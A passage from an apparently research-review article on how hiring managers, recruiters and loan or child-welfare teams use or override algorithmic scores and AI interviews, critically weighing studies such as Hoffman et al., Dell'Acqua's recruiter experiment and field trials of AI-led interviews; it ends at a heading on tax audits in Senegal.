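The researchers could measure output per hour for about a quarter of hires, at six of the firms. Managers who made more exceptions did not have more productive hires. The estimate was slightly negative, and its margin of error rules out all but a trivial improvement, so these managers were unlikely to be accepting shorter tenure in exchange for faster workers. But the test did not clearly increase output per hour either, and hired greens produced no more per hour than hired reds. The evidence for trusting the test over the manager in these firms is therefore mostly about turnover.

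Managers may also have hired against the score to meet their own targets. A manager at the testing company told Hoffman and colleagues that recruiters always have targets for filling jobs, such as 20 new workers by 1 March. Many also have targets for short-term tenure, such as the share of hires who last 90 days. A recruiter who hires an available yellow applicant now, instead of waiting for a green one, may be doing what the firm rewards. In the model this counts as bias because it lowers the quality of hires, but the remedy would be to change the targets.

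### Later evidence, including skilled jobs

Hoffman and colleagues warn that managers' private information may be worth more in skilled jobs with complicated tasks, or where managers work alongside the people they hire and can learn from their mistakes. Later research has not tested this by repeating their comparison of managers, though several studies come close. *Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026) still relies on the 2018 study for the claim that managers who override job tests do worse.

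In Washington, DC, the public schools scored teaching applicants on a written test, an interview and a sample lesson. Those who passed went on a list of recommended candidates, but principals could also hire from outside it. In *Teacher Applicant Hiring and Teacher Performance*, Jacob, Rockoff and colleagues (2018) followed more than 7,000 people who applied between 2011 and 2013. Making the list greatly improved an applicant's chances of an offer. In 2013, 45% of those just above the sample-lesson cutoff received one, compared with 7% of those just below it.

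Among people on the list, the scores predicted performance well but were only weakly related to who got hired. Jacob and colleagues combined the scores with academic records, and the top quarter of hires on this combined measure later performed 0.71 standard deviations better than the bottom quarter. This gap was about twice as large as the typical improvement of new teachers over their first three years.

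The principals seem not to have used useful information, which is some evidence that Hoffman and colleagues' finding extends to skilled work. But the website listed candidates alphabetically, and principals had to click further to see a score. The district did not record whether they did, so it is unclear whether principals rejected the scores or never saw them. Jacob and colleagues also did not compare principals who followed the scores closely with those who did not. Much of the performance measure came from classroom observations, many of which the principals did themselves.

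Los Angeles introduced a similar system for hiring teachers in 2014, with a pass mark of 80 out of 100. According to the Fordham Institute's *The effectiveness of Los Angeles's new teacher hiring and screening process*, about 10% of the applicants cleared for hiring had scored below the pass mark and received an exemption, in some cases because a principal asked for one. Exempted applicants were less likely than the others to be hired. Teachers with higher scores did more for their pupils' test results and got better evaluations, but they were no more likely to stay. Judging them by how long they stayed would have missed most of what the scores predicted, which is a reason to be cautious about using that measure in skilled jobs.

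Overrides can also depend on things other than judgment. In a news release from the University of Illinois College of Education (2025), a researcher named Nelson describes principals who used their contacts in the district office to get applicants exempted from a screening test. Other principals had no such contacts or felt uncomfortable asking. Some of the exempted applicants might have passed anyway, and the principal only wanted to speed things up. A count of exceptions among these principals would partly measure which of them had contacts in the district office.

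*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studied recruiters who chose people to interview for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a large American company. These recruiters saw no score to override, but the study tests whether their own judgment was useful. The company hired 10% of the applicants they picked, compared with an estimated 32% of those a machine-learning model would have picked. Applications were assigned to recruiters at random, and the strict recruiters' choices did no better than the lenient ones', which suggests that the strict ones were not spotting hidden talent. The main outcome was whether the company hired the person, not how well they did the job. Performance ratings existed for only a few people, but these also favoured the model.

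Alidaee and colleagues show why the harm from overriding a score may vary even among routine jobs. They studied three large employers in Mexico. Each had its own machine-learning model, which used a 42-question personality test to predict whether an applicant would stay 90 days. When comparing a worker who stayed with one who left, each model ranked the one who stayed higher at least 85% of the time within its own firm, making it far more accurate than the court tools described earlier. At the other two firms, it did no better than chance, so a manager would have done no worse by ignoring a score borrowed from another employer.

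### Limiting discretion or abolishing it

In an early conference draft of the study, Hoffman and colleagues wrote that managers make exceptions "because they are biased, not because they are better informed." In the published version, they say that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, and "not only" because they know more. They also dropped a line from the 2015 abstract saying that firms could get better workers "by limiting managerial discretion."

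The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, but others have been less cautious. *Decision Traces* (Shafiq, 2026), a paper from a hiring-software company, cites the study as proof that "removing manager discretion" improves hiring. The study did not test this, because managers kept their discretion throughout, including when the test increased tenure by a quarter.

In a straight-line projection, cutting the exception rate from its average of 22% to zero would lengthen tenure by about 13%. But zero is more than two standard deviations below the average, so few managers in the data came close to it, and the last exceptions to be eliminated might be the good ones. Banning exceptions would also stop managers who have valuable private information from using it, and Hoffman and colleagues add that a ban could demoralise the rest. A ban could also change who gets hired. In Li and colleagues'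 study, an ordinary learned model would have cut the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic from 9.4% to 4.2%, while a version designed to try out less familiar kinds of applicant would have raised it to 24.3%.

Firms have options between full discretion and none. They could restrict only the managers with the worst records, tell managers how their past hires turned out, or tie pay more closely to results. In an interview for Analysis Group's *The Hiring Revolution*, Hoffman said that the pattern "was not uniform across all managers" and that firms should guide human judgment alongside the tools. A firm could also cap the number of exceptions so that managers save them for the applicants they feel surest about. This would work well for managers who know which hunches to trust, but overconfident managers might use their exceptions on the wrong applicants.

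## Recruiters given better and worse AI: does a good score reduce effort?

The hiring managers in the 15 service firms often trusted their own opinions of applicants too much. Reviewers can also stop forming an opinion, because the score is usually right and reading the file takes time. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this by giving recruiters AI tools of different quality. Recruiters with a mediocre tool spent about 50% longer on each application, but there is little evidence that the extra time improved their decisions.

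### When checking stops being worthwhile

In Dell'Acqua's model, a reviewer sees the tool's recommendation and can either accept it or check the case, which takes time and attention. A better tool makes fewer errors for the reviewer to find, so checking is less useful but takes just as much effort.

Suppose that a reviewer who checks the tool's answer decides correctly 95% of the time, but thinks checking is worth the effort only if it raises the chance of a right decision by more than 15 percentage points. With a tool that is right 75% of the time, checking adds 20 points, so the reviewer checks and 95% of decisions are right. With a tool that is right 85% of the time, checking adds only 10 points, so the reviewer stops checking and only 85% of decisions are right, fewer than with the worse tool.

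The reviewer is behaving sensibly, because after subtracting any effort spent checking, each case is worth 0.80 to her with the weaker tool and 0.85 with the stronger one. The firm loses because it cares about the errors and not about her effort. It could get her to check again by making a right decision worth more than one and a half times as much to her as it is now, perhaps through a bonus.

In Dell'Acqua's own version, the tool's predictions are more certain for some cases than others, and the reviewer checks only the doubtful ones. A more precise tool leaves fewer doubtful cases, so more decisions go unchecked. He also assumes that checking always gives the right answer, so a reviewer who distrusts the tool too much never makes a worse decision as a result. He acknowledges that this is a simplification. The argument still works if checking is imperfect, as long as a reviewer who checks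 does better than the tool.

### The experiment

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters through an online platform. He paid their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter read 44 résumés for a software engineering job and decided which applicants to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The résumés described real people who had taken a mathematics test in an international survey of adult skills. The recruiters could not see the test scores, but Dell'Acqua could, so he knew whether each decision was right, including the rejections, which avoids the problem of selective labels. However, the recruiters had no interviews or references, so they had very little private information.

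He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with one of three tools, and told those with a tool how accurate it was. Two of the tools were prediction models that software engineers had built for an earlier experiment, one right about 75% of the time and the other about 85%. The third always gave the correct answer, and he told its users it was right more than 99% of the time. Everyone began with four résumés without AI and eight practice résumés under their assigned condition, with feedback after each. The results cover the remaining 32 résumés and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

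The table adds each tool's estimated effect to the average for recruiters without AI.

| | No AI | 75% tool | 85% tool | Perfect tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per résumé | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per résumé | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Confidence-weighted accuracy (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

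Recruiters with the 75% tool spent far longer on each résumé than those with the 85% tool, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But recruiters with the 85% tool took about as long as those with no AI, so the stronger tool did not clearly make them less attentive. The weaker tool slowed recruiters down by about 12 seconds per résumé in the first half of the task and 8 seconds in the second.

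Recruiters had to click buttons to see a résumé's details, and the groups did not differ clearly in how much they opened. Recruiters with the weaker tool may have read the same details more carefully, or they may have spent the time wondering whether to believe the tool.

Recruiters agreed more often with the tools they knew to be better, as one would expect. That ranking is more credible than the 53% agreement figure for the weakest tool, which is hard to believe. If a person is right 72% of the time, a tool is right 75% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they would agree in about 61% of cases even if the person never saw the tool's advice. For the 53% to fit the accuracy in the table, recruiters would have had to catch about 95% of the tool's errors while rejecting nearly a third of its correct recommendations.

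Recruiters with the weaker tool made the right decision one percentage point more often than those with the stronger tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with the perfect tool still wrongly overrode it 15% of the time.

Recruiters also rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 5. These ratings were used to score confidence-weighted accuracy, from 1 for a wrong decision made with full confidence to 10 for a right one made with full confidence. Recruiters with the weaker tool scored 0.21 points higher, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with more controls).

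People can score higher on this measure by reporting more confidence, without judging applicants any better. If they are right about three-quarters of the time, reporting one more step of confidence on every answer adds about half a point to their score. The recruiters who spent longer on each résumé may simply have felt more confident.

Dell'Acqua attributes the weaker tool's advantage to experienced recruiters. The weaker tool raised their accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for less experienced recruiters, but the margins of error are too wide to establish that the two groups differed.

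### Jason Collins's critique

Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024) responds to a description of the experiment in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*. Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. He is wrong about those with none, because in Dell'Acqua's figures recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those without AI.

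Collins's main objection is that the experiment makes a better case for removing the recruiters than for getting them to pay more attention. He reads the results as accuracy of about 72% without AI, 75% with the weaker tool and 74% with the stronger one. The stronger tool would have been right 85% of the time on its own, which is better than all three groups and equal to the recruiters who were given the correct answers. Recruiters' overrides of the stronger tool lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Recruiters with the weaker tool did about as well as the tool would have done alone, so their overrides didn't improve accuracy overall.

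Other experiments have produced similar results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 study by Green and Chen in which people with algorithmic advice made better predictions than people without it, but significantly worse ones than the algorithm.

The figures also conflict with an assumption in Dell'Acqua's model, that a reviewer who checks will do better than the tool. These recruiters were right 72% of the time on their own, less often than even the weaker tool. If checking is less accurate than the tool, a reviewer who stops checking, or "falls asleep", may improve the decisions. The experiment is therefore a poor test of the danger it is named after, which arises only when the reviewer has useful information that the tool lacks. Likewise, Collins's proposal to remove the recruiters suits a simple prediction task like this one, but not necessarily a job in which the reviewer has interviewed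 the applicant.

Collins's second objection is statistical. He understands that Dell'Acqua emphasised the confidence-weighted measure when registering the study in advance, but he could not check because the registration was not public. Dell'Acqua says he registered both measures. Only the confidence-weighted measure shows a difference between the two tools, and only barely. Collins also expects that the stronger tool alone would have beaten the recruiters on that measure, if it produced confidence ratings.

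Collins points out that the descriptions of the two tools differed in several ways, any of which could have changed how recruiters behaved. Recruiters read that the stronger tool had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the company was "very pleased" with the results. The weaker tool had performed "well" and made "some" mistakes, and the company was "pleased". The stronger tool was described as right in the "vast majority" of cases, about 85%, and the weaker one in the "large majority", about 75%. Collins suspects that the percentages had no effect, because people tend not to react differently to numbers in that range. If the praise made recruiters less careful, a firm could keep the better tool and describe it more modestly.

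The practice round does not remove this doubt, because few people would notice the difference between the tools over only eight résumés. The stronger tool would average 1.2 errors and the weaker tool would average 2.

Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort. That seems right. The gap in time is large, and it shows that people adjust their attention to what they believe about a tool, whether that belief comes from the numbers or the adjectives used to describe it. The claim that a worse tool leads to better decisions has much weaker support, but summaries still repeat it. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, from the HBS AI Institute at Harvard, where Dell'Acqua works, calls the results "clear and striking" and still cites the 2022 working paper.

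### Do scores reduce effort elsewhere?

A larger and more recent experiment found that AI advice does reduce effort, but that the reduction matters little. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had about 3,500 people in the United States judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each right answer and could look things up. In some conditions they also saw the probability that the language model GPT-4o gave of the statement being true.

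When participants saw the probability, the share of statements they said they checked with an outside source fell from 69% to 63%, and the average time per statement fell from 48 seconds to 45. As Dell'Acqua's model predicts, participants saved more time when the AI's prediction was more certain. They saved about seven seconds on statements the AI rated very likely to be true, but only one second on statements where its prediction was uncertain.

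Even so, participants gave more right answers with the AI's probability (72.3%) than without it (68.9%). Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the reduced effort barely affected the quality of participants' own information, except on statements the AI rated as probably false. Their main mistake was placing too much confidence in what they had found themselves. They would have done better to follow the AI whenever it gave a fairly high or low probability.

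These participants were members of the public with little at stake. Loan committees at a Colombian small-business lender reacted in the opposite way, and their pay depended partly on whether borrowers repaid. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) reports a four-month trial at this bank, starting in late 2010. A consultancy had built the bank a statistical model that estimated each applicant's risk of default. The trial randomly determined whether the committee would get this score for each of 1,421 applications.

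Committees spent an average of 4.7 minutes on an application without a score and about 45 seconds longer when they had one. Having a score also reduced the share of applications left undecided by about 40%. In those cases, the committee passed the application to a regional manager or sent the loan officer back for more information. The extra effort went mostly into difficult cases, such as requests for larger loans.

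Dell'Acqua's model cannot explain this result, because it assumes that a score can only replace effort. A score can also make effort more productive. With a score, a committee may be able to decide a hard case that it would otherwise have given up on. Paravisini and Schoar give more weight to another explanation, that members worked harder because their colleagues would soon be able to use a score to check whether their judgment had been reasonable.

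Time is also an imperfect measure of attention, since a reviewer can spend less time but look at more useful information. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied teams of social workers in a Colorado county who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams had access to a score from 1 to 20, based on a machine-learning model that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022.

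Children whose cases came with a score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families. The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills infer from the teams' notes that, with a score, the teams didn't have to piece together a family's history and could focus more on the new allegation and recent changes at home. They also cite a trial of a similar tool elsewhere in which discussions became slightly shorter.

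This is the most encouraging evidence that a score can improve attention, but it is not conclusive. The notes are only an indirect record of what people thought about. The fall in the combined index of harm to children was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), so Collins's suspicion of borderline results would apply here too. Grimon and Mills had specified the six hospital measures in advance but not how to combine them.

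### Keeping reviewers attentive

Dell'Acqua suggests that firms may sometimes want a lower-quality tool, or one designed to keep people engaged. A related idea is to give reviewers less detail about what the tool predicts. Agarwal and colleagues tested several such arrangements, and their results are below.

| Arrangement | Right answers |
|---|---|
| People decide without AI | 68.9% |
| People see the AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
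| People see one of three broad probabilities | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides the cases it is confident about, people decide the rest without AI | 74.7% |
| AI decides the cases it is confident about, people see its probability for the rest | 74.9% |

Hiding the AI's prediction increased effort but made the answers worse, and showing only a broad version of it changed almost nothing. The best results came from sending people only the cases where the AI was unsure. This also saves effort, because people don't spend time on cases where they would probably make the decision worse. Showing people the AI's probability for these cases made no detectable difference.

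The advantage of keeping people involved may shrink as the tools improve. In a 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would be right 86.4% of the time by itself with internet access, and 86.7% of the time if people handled the cases where its confidence was lowest.

Another common proposal is to ask for the reviewer's judgment before showing the score, so that the score cannot replace it. In the Colombian trial, the committee had to record a provisional decision first in some of the cases with a score, knowing that the score would follow. Committees reached a final decision in 95% of these cases, compared with 93% when they saw the score from the start and 89% when they never saw one. Asking first did no harm, but it was not clearly better than showing the score from the start, because the first two figures are too close to tell apart and default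 rates were similar.

Committees almost never changed a provisional decision after seeing the score. About three-quarters of the increase in decisions had already happened by then, so Paravisini and Schoar think the expectation of a score mattered more than the information in it. A provisional decision is also easier to make because it isn't binding. But if people almost never revise their first answer, the score can correct few mistakes. That may be acceptable when the first answers are good, but it would have preserved many errors among Dell'Acqua's recruiters.

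Discouraging people from relying on a tool doesn't necessarily make them work harder. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants who had been made to think about their image followed an AI less often, although they knew it was 85% accurate. They spent no more time on the task, and the answers they substituted were right only about a quarter of the time. If an agency's override rate rose after a campaign against over-reliance, the agency could easily mistake the increase for a sign that staff were checking cases more carefully.

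Two conditions probably helped the Colorado teams. Someone read the whole allegation aloud before anyone looked up the score, and the model did not use the allegation to calculate the score. The team therefore could not judge from a high score whether the new report was serious, and still had to discuss it. Grimon and Mills did not vary either condition, so the effect of these conditions is uncertain. Stronger incentives are the remedy that follows most directly from Dell'Acqua's model, but he did not vary the size of the recruiters' bonus.

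## Language models in hiring: biased recommendations and AI-led interviews

The scores in the earlier sections summarise existing records. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text, can also create the material a recruiter judges, for instance by interviewing the applicant. In 2025, 43% of American organisations used some form of AI for personnel tasks, up from 26% a year earlier, according to Society for Human Resource Management figures cited in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026).

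In a laboratory experiment, people choosing between similar applicants closely followed racially biased recommendations. In field trials, recruiters who worked from AI-led interviews chose applicants at least as well as those who did not. The trials provide much less evidence on whether recruiters notice when a model is wrong.

### What the recruiter sees

A checklist gives the same total for the same answers every time, and its designers have usually tested it against past outcomes. A language model's output may be neither consistent nor tested. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of models that evaluate résumés, ran each of 210 résumés through each model 20 times because the answers can change between runs, even at the setting meant to keep them stable. A rating of "strong match" can be treated as an estimate of how long someone will stay in the job only if somebody has compared past ratings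 with personnel records.

The output can take several forms, including rankings and summaries. Some systems rank applicants by converting the job description and each résumé into a list of numbers, then putting the résumés whose numbers are closest to the job description's at the top. A high rank therefore means that a résumé resembles the job description. A summary is easier to read than a ranking but harder to check, because the recruiter has to go back to the original to see what it leaves out.

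The recruitment platform micro1 uses a language model to interview applicants for 30 to 40 minutes. The recruiter then gets a rating for each skill, from "Not Familiar" to "Senior", an overall score out of 100, a score for whether the applicant followed the rules, and a link to the video and transcript. Recruiters usually don't open the link. The managers in the 15 service firms could weigh the test's colour rating against their own interviews, but a recruiter who reads only the report has no information from the interview beyond what the report contains.

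### Shortlists that followed a biased model

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested what people do when AI recommendations favour one race. The study had usable data from 528 participants, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They read résumés for 16 jobs, half paying roughly $110,000 to $135,000 a year and half paying $30,000 to $35,000.

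In each round, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two were White men, two were equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Names and memberships of student and ethnic associations signalled the candidates' race. Everyone did one round without recommendations, then three rounds, in random order, in which the recommendations had no bias, moderate bias or severe bias.

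The researchers simulated the AI recommendations in the experiment. They set the moderate bias by running the résumés through three small open models from 2023 and 2024 (E5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral), which favoured White candidates. They also tested the same bias in reverse. Under severe bias, the simulated system recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other.

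The table shows how often the recommendations favoured White candidates, and how often participants chose two White candidates and one other.

| Recommendations | Favouring White, high-paid jobs | White majority chosen, high-paid jobs | Favouring White, low-paid jobs | White majority chosen, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Balanced | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
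| Moderately pro-White | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderately anti-White | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severely pro-White | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severely anti-White | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Participants showed no clear racial preference when choosing on their own, but when the recommendations were moderately biased, their choices matched them almost exactly. They followed severely biased recommendations slightly less closely.

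The 90% figure is the share of shortlists with a White majority. Every shortlist in the analysis had to split two to one, so White candidates held about 63% of the places, up from half without recommendations and close to the 67% maximum the task allowed. Anyone who accepted both severely biased recommendations automatically got a majority of the favored race, so the result would be 90% if four-fifths of participants accepted both and the rest ignored the advice.

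Participants also lost nothing by following the advice, because the four main candidates were equally good. A hurried person with no other reason to prefer one could sensibly use the recommendation to break the tie. The experiment shows how discrimination can get past a human reviewer, since each shortlist is defensible by itself and the harm is visible only when someone looks at hundreds of them together. It doesn't show that people would pass over a clearly better applicant because a model recommended someone else.

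Some of the closeness may come from how Wilson and colleagues cleaned the data. They dropped the 15% of rounds in which the participant picked the unqualified candidate. The system never recommended that candidate, so in some of these rounds people had ignored the advice. The researchers then removed another 429 rounds because of an error in the recommendations, leaving 1,526.

### Bias tests and self-awareness

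The experiment also tested a possible remedy. Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly a person sorts words and pictures, as a sign of whether they unconsciously link a race with high or low status. Employers already use such tests in bias training.

Participants who took the test first chose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job about 13 percentage points more often, such as by favouring Black candidates more for high-paid jobs. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The pattern also covered rounds with and without recommendations, so it does not show that the test made people resist a biased model. They may simply have become more conscious of race. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases,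 study finds* (2025) suggests that including such tests in hiring training may reduce bias. This is worth trying, but the findings do not firmly establish it.

Participants were poor judges of how much the recommendations influenced them. Those who said the recommendations were unimportant shifted by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it ran against them. This exploratory analysis suggests that people discount a bias if they recognise it, but fail to notice one they don't expect. A firm would therefore learn little by asking its recruiters whether the software influenced them.

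### From volunteers to recruiters

The participants were members of the public, many of whom had a little hiring experience, although HR Dive, a trade publication, reported the findings as being about "human recruiters". Their hiring experience did not predict their choices, which gives slight support for generalising the findings to recruiters, but having hired a few people is different from screening applicants every day.

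Professional recruiters have more reason to be careful, since an employer can face a discrimination claim and a bad shortlist annoys the hiring manager. They also see many applicants for the same job, so they are more likely to notice a pattern. They may also trust the software less. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites research by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux in which recruiters trusted a human expert's recommendations more than an AI's. But a recruiter with hundreds of résumés may have less than a minute for each, which gives them more need for a tie-breaker. Although the experiment is good evidence that a human reviewer does not automatically remove a model's bias, it is only a weak guide to how much of that bias a recruiter would pass on.

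### An AI interview before the recruiter's choice

Field trials with real vacancies have had more favourable results. In *Better Together* (2025), Aka, Palikot and colleagues randomly divided 36,862 applicants for a junior software job on micro1 between ordinary résumé screening and a process that began with an AI interview. Recruiters chose 35 finalists from each group. A human interviewer who did not know which group the finalists came from passed 54% of those from the AI-interview group and 34% of those from the résumé-screening group.

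That gap of 20 percentage points amounts to 19 people against 12. Although tens of thousands of people applied, the comparison covers only 70 finalists, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. Adjusting for résumé scores and other recorded differences raises the estimate to 26 points and makes it statistically significant. A 2026 revision, *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, leaves out people who applied more than once, which reduces the total to 34,493. Of these, 74% were in the AI group instead of the planned 70%. That discrepancy is far too large to be due to chance, but the two groups looked similar on nearly all recorded characteristics.

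The better results may reflect applicants' motivation rather than better information about their skills. Three-quarters of the applicants invited to the AI interview never completed it. Five months later, 21% of those who completed it and failed listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who never completed it. Aka and colleagues think finishing the interview was a sign of motivation. If so, requiring the interview filtered out less committed applicants, regardless of the report's assessment of the rest.

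Such a filter can also remove people a firm wants. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) studied about 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs. According to Aka and colleagues' summary, the share who continued fell by about 53% when applicants had to record an interview for an AI to assess, and the losses were largest among women and the best-qualified applicants. The micro1 process also moved work from the firm to the applicants, who spent an estimated 53 hours in interviews for every hour it saved a recruiter.

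The software did most of the selecting, although recruiters could choose any applicant. It gave a "pass" label to applicants who reached a cutoff on skills, experience and the proctoring score, and only 287 of 25,536 did. In practice, recruiters concentrated on this group and made the final choice of 35 from it.

### Did the report help, or the recruiter?

The 2026 revision adds an experiment that removes the effect of dropping out. It included 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs, all of whom had completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly divided them between recruiters who saw the interview report and recruiters who saw only the résumé and its automated score. The recruiters chose 140 finalists. About 46% of those chosen with the report passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. The difference of 17.5 points was statistically significant (p =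 0.034).

Recruiters with the report clearly used it, choosing people with slightly weaker résumé scores but much better skill ratings. Of their finalists, 48% were rated at least "Mid-level" in every skill, compared with 23% of those chosen by recruiters without the report.

It is less certain that the information caused the whole improvement. The most candidates any recruiter reviewed was 266, which was everyone in the no-report group for the front-end engineering job, so one person seems to have chosen that entire shortlist. The whole experiment may have involved only a handful of recruiters. Random assignment made the candidates in the two groups similar, but if there were only a few recruiters, those in the report group may have happened to be more skilled, which would produce the same kind of result.

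A separate analysis avoids this problem by leaving out the recruiter's judgment. Aka and colleagues trained statistical models to predict which of 4,372 past candidates had passed a final interview. Adding the AI's ratings raised the area under the curve from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior jobs and from 0.78 to 0.86 for other jobs. The ratings therefore contain useful information, especially about people with short careers. One likely reason is that candidates exaggerate on their résumés. In the larger trial, 21% of those who completed the interview had listed a required skill that the AI rated "Not Familiar". An independent developer who reviewed 60 interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's judgments on whether a candidate had shown any skill.

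This still doesn't show that recruiters improved on the ratings. To find out, researchers would have to compare the recruiters' shortlists with shortlists of the same length based only on the ratings, as Angelova and colleagues did for bail judges. The trials also measured success in an interview, not in a job. Two of the four authors work for micro1.

### Seventy thousand applicants in the Philippines

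In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) also tracked applicants after they were hired. Their partner, PSG Global Solutions, recruits call-centre staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, it received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice of the two. All interviews followed the same guide. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test, and a human recruiter decided whether to make an offer.

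The main comparison covers 53,660 applications assigned directly to one kind of interviewer. The last row is calculated from the counts of people who started and stayed.

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Still employed after a month, among those who started | 82.0% | 81.9% |

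Offers rose by 12%, job starts by 18% and the number of people still employed after a month by 17%. Of the firm's recruiters who were surveyed, 48% had predicted that AI would lower retention and only 13% that it would raise it.

Retention increased because the firm found more workers, not because each was more likely to stay. Among people who started, the retention rate was the same in both groups. This is still a gain, because a recruiter who had lowered the standard would probably have hired people who left sooner. In a 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel add that hired workers' productivity did not fall either.

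### Better questions or different judges?

Jabarian and Henkel mainly credit the AI with collecting better information. Its interviews covered an average of 6.8 topics, compared with 5.5 for human recruiters. Half of the AI interviews covered ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. In the 2026 revision, they argue that the AI's advantage is consistency, because it asks everyone much the same things while still responding to their answers.

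Some of this difference arose because short interviews cover few topics, and human recruiters ended many more interviews early when the applicant seemed unsuitable. The AI usually continued. Some applicants may therefore have received offers because their interviews weren't cut short, rather than because the AI asked better questions. Average language scores among those tested were also slightly lower in the AI group, as one would expect if weaker applicants got further.

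The trial changed the recruiter's role as well as the interviewer. Recruiters conducted the human-led interviews and later judged them, but they judged the AI-led interviews only from a recording and transcript. They gave the AI-led interviews higher scores, averaging 2.01 out of 3 compared with 1.90, because they gave fewer of the lowest marks. The answers may have been better, or recruiters may be more lenient about a weak interview when they didn't conduct it. Asking recruiters to judge interviews conducted by colleagues would help to separate these explanations, but in the trial the only human-led interviews they reviewed were their own.

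The evidence is clearer that recruiters changed how they weighed what they knew. The figures below are for applicants who came to a recruitment site in person, and show how much more likely an offer became when a score was one standard deviation higher.

| Score | After a human interview | After an AI interview |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | 10.0 points | 7.1 points |
| Language test | 11.5 points | 13.7 points |
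| Reasoning test | 2.8 points | 2.9 points |

After an AI interview, recruiters relied less on their own interview score and somewhat more on the language test, though the increase for the test is only borderline significant. The drop in reliance on the interview score was largest among recruiters who said interviews mattered more than tests. They may have distrusted the AI's conversations. But a recruiter who meets an applicant also forms an impression that affects both the score and the offer. Without the meeting, the score and the offer would be less closely linked even if the recruiter trusted the AI completely.

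It isn't clear whether the new weights were better. More applicants succeeded overall, but the study does not test whether the same recruiters would have done better or worse with the old weights. It also provides little evidence about effort, the subject of Dell'Acqua's experiment. The median time from interview to offer rose from 2.6 days to 6.7 among successful remote applicants, but this mostly measures how long files waited, and recruiters may have spent less time on each one.

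Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended. The firm had no role in the analysis.

### Which models recruiters are using

The two field trials involved real recruiters, but neither identifies the system well enough for others to repeat the work. PSG's supplier is confidential, and micro1 keeps its prompts and its method of combining ratings secret. Jabarian and Henkel used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash only to process the transcripts afterwards. *Can AI Judge You?* names recent models (MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B), but no recruiters took part in its tests.

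*Resume-ing Control* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 recruiting professionals about their use of generative AI. The recruiters believed they kept the final say, but the software increasingly shaped the information they used to decide. Like Pruss's interviews with judges, these interviews cannot measure how many decisions changed.

Newer models may conduct better interviews and show less of the racial bias that Wilson and colleagues found in the models they tested, or they may show a different bias that recruiters are less prepared for. A researcher can still recompute a Virginia defendant's score from 2002 by hand, but nobody outside the suppliers can put the 2025 applicants' answers through the same AI interviewer again or find out what a later version would have told the recruiter.

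## Tax audits in Senegal and inspections of fake firms in India

Judges have to decide every bail case, but tax inspectors with more cases than time can leave some untouched. When they skip cases that a risk score selected, they override the score without recording a decision. In Senegal, inspectors carried out fewer of the audits selected by a scoring formula than of those they had chosen themselves, and the formula's audits found about half as much evasion. In an Indian state, a model identified fake firms accurately, but inspecting those firms did not clearly lead the tax department to cancel more registrations or recover more tax.

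### How Senegal's formula scored firms

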